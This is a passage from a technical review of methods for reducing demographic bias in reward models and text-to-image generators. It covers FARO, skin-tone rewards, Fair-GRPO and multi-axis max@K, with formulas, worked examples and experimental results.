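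Separate directions for race and gender can miss combinations of the two. In the earlier regression example, the mean scores were 0.4 for white men, 0.2 for white women, 0.0 for Black men and −0.6 for Black women. If a filter removed exactly the average race and gender gaps, white women and Black men would score 0.2 higher than white men and Black women, but an auditor who checked only the race and gender averages would find no gap.

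Evidence from other biases also suggests that the method has limits. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used the same kind of projection on reward models and reduced their biases about length, uncertainty and answer position. Projection helped less with faults that didn't fit a single direction. Race may be one of the harder cases, because viewers infer it from skin, hair and face shape together. Correcting VLM rewards may be harder still, because they combine the image with the prompt before scoring, so a direction that a probe finds with one prompt may not work with another.

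The filter causes a different problem when the prompt names a group. For "a photo of a female doctor", a picture of a woman should score higher than a picture of a man, but the filter removes the information that the reward model needs to tell them apart. The KL penalty would still keep the generator close to its base model, so it wouldn't necessarily lose the ability to draw a female doctor, but it would get no reward for drawing one more reliably. A developer could switch the filter off for prompts that name a group, if a word list or a language model can identify them. The reported prompt fidelity doesn't show whether this is necessary, because a failure on the few prompts that name a group would barely change an average over ordinary prompts.

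Even a perfect filter only prevents the reward from adding to the skew, and leaves the base model's own skew in place.

### Constraining the reward model while it learns

Choi and colleagues' method for language models, FARO, changes how the reward model learns. The demographic groups it considers are those of the people who write the prompts or are mentioned in them. For each preference pair, the reward model gives the answer a person chose a probability of p = σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The developer picks one of three constraints.

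| Constraint | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average p |
| Equalised odds | The average p among pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the average among pairs that it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average p among people who share an attribute that the model may use, such as age |

Despite its name, the last constraint doesn't use matched texts that differ only in a demographic attribute. Because the winner is always the answer the person chose, demographic parity here means the reward model predicts every group's choices equally well. FARO trains on PRISM, the collection of conversations behind the earlier audit of agreement with users, so it addresses whose preferences count. It doesn't limit how much the reward favours pictures of men when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

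Training looks for the reward model that solves

minimise over r, maximise over λ ≥ 0: L(r) + Σ λᵢ (|q₁ − qᵢ| − γᵢ).

In this Lagrangian, L is the usual preference loss, q₁ is the average p for a reference group, qᵢ is the average for group i, and γᵢ is the difference that the developer will tolerate. If the averages are 0.70 and 0.62 and the tolerance is 0.02, the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.06, so the penalty weight λ for that group, which starts at zero, rises. The next round of training then penalizes the same gap more heavily. Once the gap is within the tolerance, λ falls again.

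Comparing every group with one reference group reduces the number of comparisons for ten groups from 45 to 9, but two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference can be 0.04 apart. Choi and colleagues show that the error in a group's average shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about 4.5 times as large for a group with 50 pairs as for one with 1,000. Their guarantee that training will meet the constraints relies on convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack.

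A reward model can satisfy demographic parity by getting worse for the group it serves best. In the example, lowering 0.70 to 0.64 narrows the gap as much as raising 0.62 to 0.68. The preference loss discourages making the model worse for that group, but doing so may be the only option if one group's choices are harder to predict.

### What FARO's experiments tested

Choi and colleagues tested FARO with three small language models on BBQ questions whose correct answer is "unknown". A higher bias score means the model leans more towards stereotyped answers.

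| | Gemma-2-2B | Phi-3 Mini | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 14.73 | 11.91 | 11.44 |
| FARO, demographic parity | 6.81 | 9.15 | 9.11 |
| FARO, equalised odds | 12.96 | 10.86 | 10.87 |
| FARO, counterfactual fairness | 10.55 | 9.01 | 8.04 |

Gemma's bias score fell by more than half with demographic parity, but its accuracy on these questions hardly changed (63.9% before, 63.2% after). When the correct answer was "unknown", it still named a person about as often, but its guesses followed stereotypes less.

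The improvement is hard to attribute to the constraint because the baseline in the top row comes from the original language models, while the other rows come from reward models that scored the possible answers. The new data or the change of method could have lowered the scores, so a fair comparison would need a reward model trained on the same PRISM data without the constraint. The three FARO versions do share a set-up, so the difference between 6.81 and 12.96 suggests that the choice of constraint matters, at least for Gemma.

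In another test, the reward model chose one of ten answers to prompts that mention a group, and a separate model rated the answers for toxicity. With the equalised odds constraint, the chosen answers from Gemma were 19% as toxic as answers sampled directly, and those from Phi-3 Mini were 93% as toxic. On BBQ, equalised odds had helped Gemma less than any other constraint, so developers can't assume that the best constraint on one benchmark will be the best on another.

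Both tests use the reward to select among existing answers. Choi and colleagues also plot how Gemma's accuracy and fairness change with β, but they don't describe fine-tuning a language model with the reward. The claim that FARO leads to a fairer trained generator therefore depends on their mathematics.

### Why a fairer reward doesn't guarantee a fairer generator

According to the FARO paper's theorem, if two copies of a language model train with the same β, one with a FARO reward and one with an ordinary reward, the first will be at least as fair as the second, up to a small error. The proof relies on the claim that larger reward gaps lead to larger gaps in the language model's behaviour. But that behaviour also depends on the base model, and a biased reward can offset a biased base model.

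As a counterexample, suppose a chatbot gives detailed answers to 90% of questions from group A and 50% of questions from group B. People in group A choose between detailed and short answers at random, while people in group B choose the detailed answer 55.5% of the time. An ordinary reward model learns a reward gap between detailed and short answers of 0 for group A and 0.22 for group B. At β = 0.1, training raises group B's share of detailed answers to 90%, equal to group A's.

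Exact demographic parity requires the reward model to predict both groups' choices equally well. It can't beat chance for group A, so it must do no better for group B, which means scoring detailed and short answers equally. The reward then meets FARO's definition of fairness exactly, but the chatbot stays at 90% and 50%. The theorem's conclusion holds in this example if the base model starts out treating the groups equally, because the reward is then the only source of unequal treatment.

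Choi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much unfairness training can add:

disparity after training ≤ disparity of the base model + √(2 × KL),

where KL is the distance between the trained model and the base model. The limit is useful only for light training. In the running example, moving group A from 60% to 65% of pictures takes a KL of at least 0.005, and the formula then allows the difference between the groups to grow by 10 percentage points, which is what happens. But a disparity can't exceed 1, so once KL reaches 0.5 the formula rules nothing out. Training that visibly changes whole answers or pictures can easily pass that point.

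### The skin-tone reward of 2024

To change the base model's own mix, the reward has to depend on several pictures together. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, did this at Pinterest with Stable Diffusion 2. For each prompt, the generator made 16 pictures, and a classifier sorted them into four skin tones. The reward was

−√(Σ (share of each tone − 1/4)²).

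The reward is 0 when each skin tone appears four times in a set of 16 pictures and −0.43 when the counts are 10, 2, 2 and 2. Every picture in a set gets the same reward, including a portrait of a dark-skinned dentist in a mostly lighter-skinned set, so the generator can learn only from differences between sets.

On prompts for 100 occupations, training reduced the imbalance from 0.556 to 0.453. That is roughly a move from counts of 12, 2, 1 and 1 to counts of 10, 2, 2 and 2. Zhang and colleagues also trained the generator with other rewards and compared the results on a wider set of prompts:

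| Trained with | ImageReward score | Skin-tone imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| No reward (base model) | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Skin-tone reward | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| Both, plus a reward for drawing the right objects | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Training with ImageReward alone made the skin tones less balanced, and training for skin tone alone lowered the ImageReward score. Combining the two rewards kept most of the gains in both skin tone balance and ImageReward score.

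Part of the fall in the ImageReward score may come from ImageReward's own bias. It ranked White people highest in the matched pictures that Abdel Magid and colleagues tested, so it could give lower scores to a more varied set of people even if the pictures were just as good. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the generator also got worse at drawing the objects in a prompt. In general, a developer shouldn't measure how much a fairness correction lowers output quality with a reward model that has the skew the correction is meant to remove.

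### Fair-GRPO and a bonus that adjusts itself

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, give each picture its own reward based on how common its group is in the set. If n of the N pictures for a prompt show the same group, each of them gets

log((N − n) / n).

In a set of eight doctors with six men and two women, each man gets a reward of log(2/6) ≈ −1.10 and each woman gets +1.10. With four of each, everyone gets 0. This is the bonus for the rarer group described at the start of the section, but nobody has to set it for each prompt, and it disappears when the set is balanced. The method, Fair-GRPO, adds up such rewards for gender, age and race.

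The KL penalty still pulls towards the base model. In a large set, a man's reward minus a woman's is −2 times the log odds of a man. If the rewards aren't standardised, training stops pushing at

new log odds = old log odds / (1 + 2/β).

If the base model draws men 90% of the time, their share falls to 68% with β = 1 and to 51% with β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used. In theory, almost none of the base model's gender skew should remain with that value.

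Race is harder because it has more categories, and a small set of pictures often lacks some of them. For such attributes, the method subtracts the average reward over all the categories and limits the result to between −5 and 5. Suppose ten pictures show eight White people, two Black people and nobody from the other three categories. The full formula adds a small constant to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is a millionth, each missing category has a reward of about 16, which raises the average to 9.7. The rewards for White and Black people then fall below −5, so both are set to −5 and training no longer favors drawing Black people over White people. A larger constant would prevent this. The race reward alone improved the results in one test, so the problem can't have occurred in every set.

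Chen and colleagues measure diversity across gender, age and race combined, using entropy divided by its highest possible value, so that 1 means equal shares. They score neutral prompts and loaded ones such as "a professional person" separately, and for the loaded prompts they report a near-worst case among nine descriptions. Stable Diffusion XL had the highest diversity of eight generators on neutral prompts (0.82) but one of the lowest on loaded prompts (0.29).

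| | SD 1.5 before | After | SD 3.5 Medium before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, neutral prompts | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Diversity, loaded prompts | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PickScore | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 5.76 | 5.79 | 5.76 |

Training used only neutral prompts, but diversity also rose on loaded prompts, and the quality scores hardly changed. The diversity figures are less certain than they appear in the table, because the same classifiers supplied the reward and measured the result. Chen and colleagues argue that the generator didn't exploit the reward, since the reward and the fairness measure rose together. But both would also rise if the generator had learned to make pictures that the classifiers mislabel. The classifiers labelled gender, age and race all correctly in 90% of 518 test pictures from the base models, but a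 test on pictures from the trained generators would be more relevant.

### Rewarding a set for every group it includes

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score a set by how clearly it shows each group at least once. For each group d, a classifier gives every picture x a score r_d(x) between 0 and 1. The reward for a set of k pictures is

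Σ_d max_x r_d(x),

which takes the best picture for each group and adds up the results. If every picture clearly shows one group and group d has a share q_d, the expected reward is

Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k].

With k = 1, the reward is the sum of the shares, which is always 1, so every mix gets the same reward. Per-image scores have the same limitation. With k = 2, a mix of 90% men and 10% women gets 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18, while equal shares get 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50. For any k above 1, equal shares receive the highest reward.

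In the simplest version of the method, the picture that scores highest for a group gets credit equal to its lead over the second-highest. Suppose three pictures score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 for "woman" and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 for "man". The third picture gets 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for "woman", the first gets 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 for "man", and the second gets nothing. Fair-GRPO would count all three as men and treat them alike. With this method, the generator can therefore move towards a group before any picture clearly shows it.

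In their main experiments, Onoda and colleagues also divide each group's credits by their standard deviation. This can turn tiny differences into large ones, as standardising rewards can in GRPO. If no picture looks at all Indian, the classifier's random errors determine which one gets the credit.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with CLIP labels for five perceived races, then used two other classifiers to check its pictures of people in 200 occupations. The table converts the fairness scores into the percentage of pictures that would have to show someone of another race for all five races to appear equally often.

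| Training | CLIP (used in training) | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46% | 57% | 40% |
| Each picture scored by itself (k = 1) | 44% | 57% | 38% |
| Counting, as in Fair-GRPO | 42% | 49% | 35% |
| Multi-axis max@K (k = 5) | 27% | 28% | 18% |

The improvement also appears with the two classifiers not used in training, which is better evidence than Chen and colleagues offer for Fair-GRPO. Scoring each picture by itself changed almost nothing, as expected mathematically. Counting helped only a little, although in theory it should nearly balance the groups. Onoda and colleagues attribute this to its all-or-nothing labels and the lack of credit for missing groups.

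Image quality didn't suffer by the usual measures. PickScore rose from 0.784 to 0.793, and the images fit the prompt about as well as before. Weak Guidance, which changes the guidance instead, achieved nearly the same fairness but lowered the prompt-fit score from 0.222 to 0.156.

The outside classifiers also show where the reward stops being reliable. When the team increased k beyond 5, fairness kept rising when measured by CLIP but levelled off when measured by the other two classifiers. A developer who looked only at CLIP would have chosen a larger k for no real gain.

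The pooled figures make the generator look more balanced than it is for any one occupation, because opposite skews across occupations can cancel. After training, only 19% of the sets of 16 pictures of a single occupation included all five races, up from 9% before. A generator that gave each race an equal share for every prompt would include all five in 86% of sets.

Results also depended on the generator and the training prompts. On FLUX.1-dev, where each training step used an eighth as many pictures, the percentage of pictures that would have to change fell from 49% to 34%, measured with FairFace. Training that generator on occupation prompts improved gender balance for occupations, but training it on prompts for an unspecified person didn't, because the two kinds of prompt produce pictures that lean towards opposite genders.

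### What each correction needs and leaves behind

The last column of the table shows what the calculations predict for a base model that draws men for 90% of doctors.

| Correction | Demographic labels | Target mix | Doctors who are men after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reward filtering | Once, to fit the probe | None | 90% |
| FARO | For every person or prompt in the preference data | None | Anything, since it doesn't limit who appears |
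| Skin-tone reward | Every training picture, from a classifier | Equal shares | Depends on the classifier's categories, which were skin tones |
| Fair-GRPO | Every training picture, from a classifier | Equal shares, or another mix | 51% at β = 0.05 |
| Multi-axis max@K | Every training picture, as scores from a classifier | Equal shares, or other weights | 53% at β = 0.05 and k = 2 |

Filtering is the easiest to add, because the developer keeps the existing reward model and trains the generator as usual. FARO requires training a new reward model on preferences linked to demographic records, which most image datasets don't have. The other three leave the reward model unchanged but need many images per prompt. They also score images with a classifier, whose errors become part of the reward.

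Using a target mix requires deciding which groups to include and what share each should have, a decision that filtering avoids. Equal shares suit a prompt for a doctor better than a prompt for a historical figure or for a wedding in a particular country, and Onoda and colleagues say that their equal target doesn't fit prompts whose context implies a group. The choice of groups matters as much as the shares. Their five races don't include Middle Eastern people, so a picture of a Middle Eastern doctor earns credit only if the classifier wrongly assigns the person to one of the five. Training could therefore make Middle Eastern people rarer in the generated images while the fairness score improves.

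None of these rewards can easily make the generator start drawing a group it never draws, because training can only reinforce pictures the generator has already made. For those groups, the base model needs better training data.

A developer can also combine the two approaches, using a filtered reward for quality and a set-based reward for demographic mix, though none of these experiments tried this. Suppose the unfiltered quality reward favours men by 0.2, β is 0.05, and Fair-GRPO's gender reward has a weight of 0.1 so that it doesn't outweigh the quality reward. The same equilibrium calculation gives 78% men with the unfiltered quality reward and 61% with a filtered one. At a weight of 1, the figures are 54% and 51%, so filtering makes more difference when the gender reward has a low weight.
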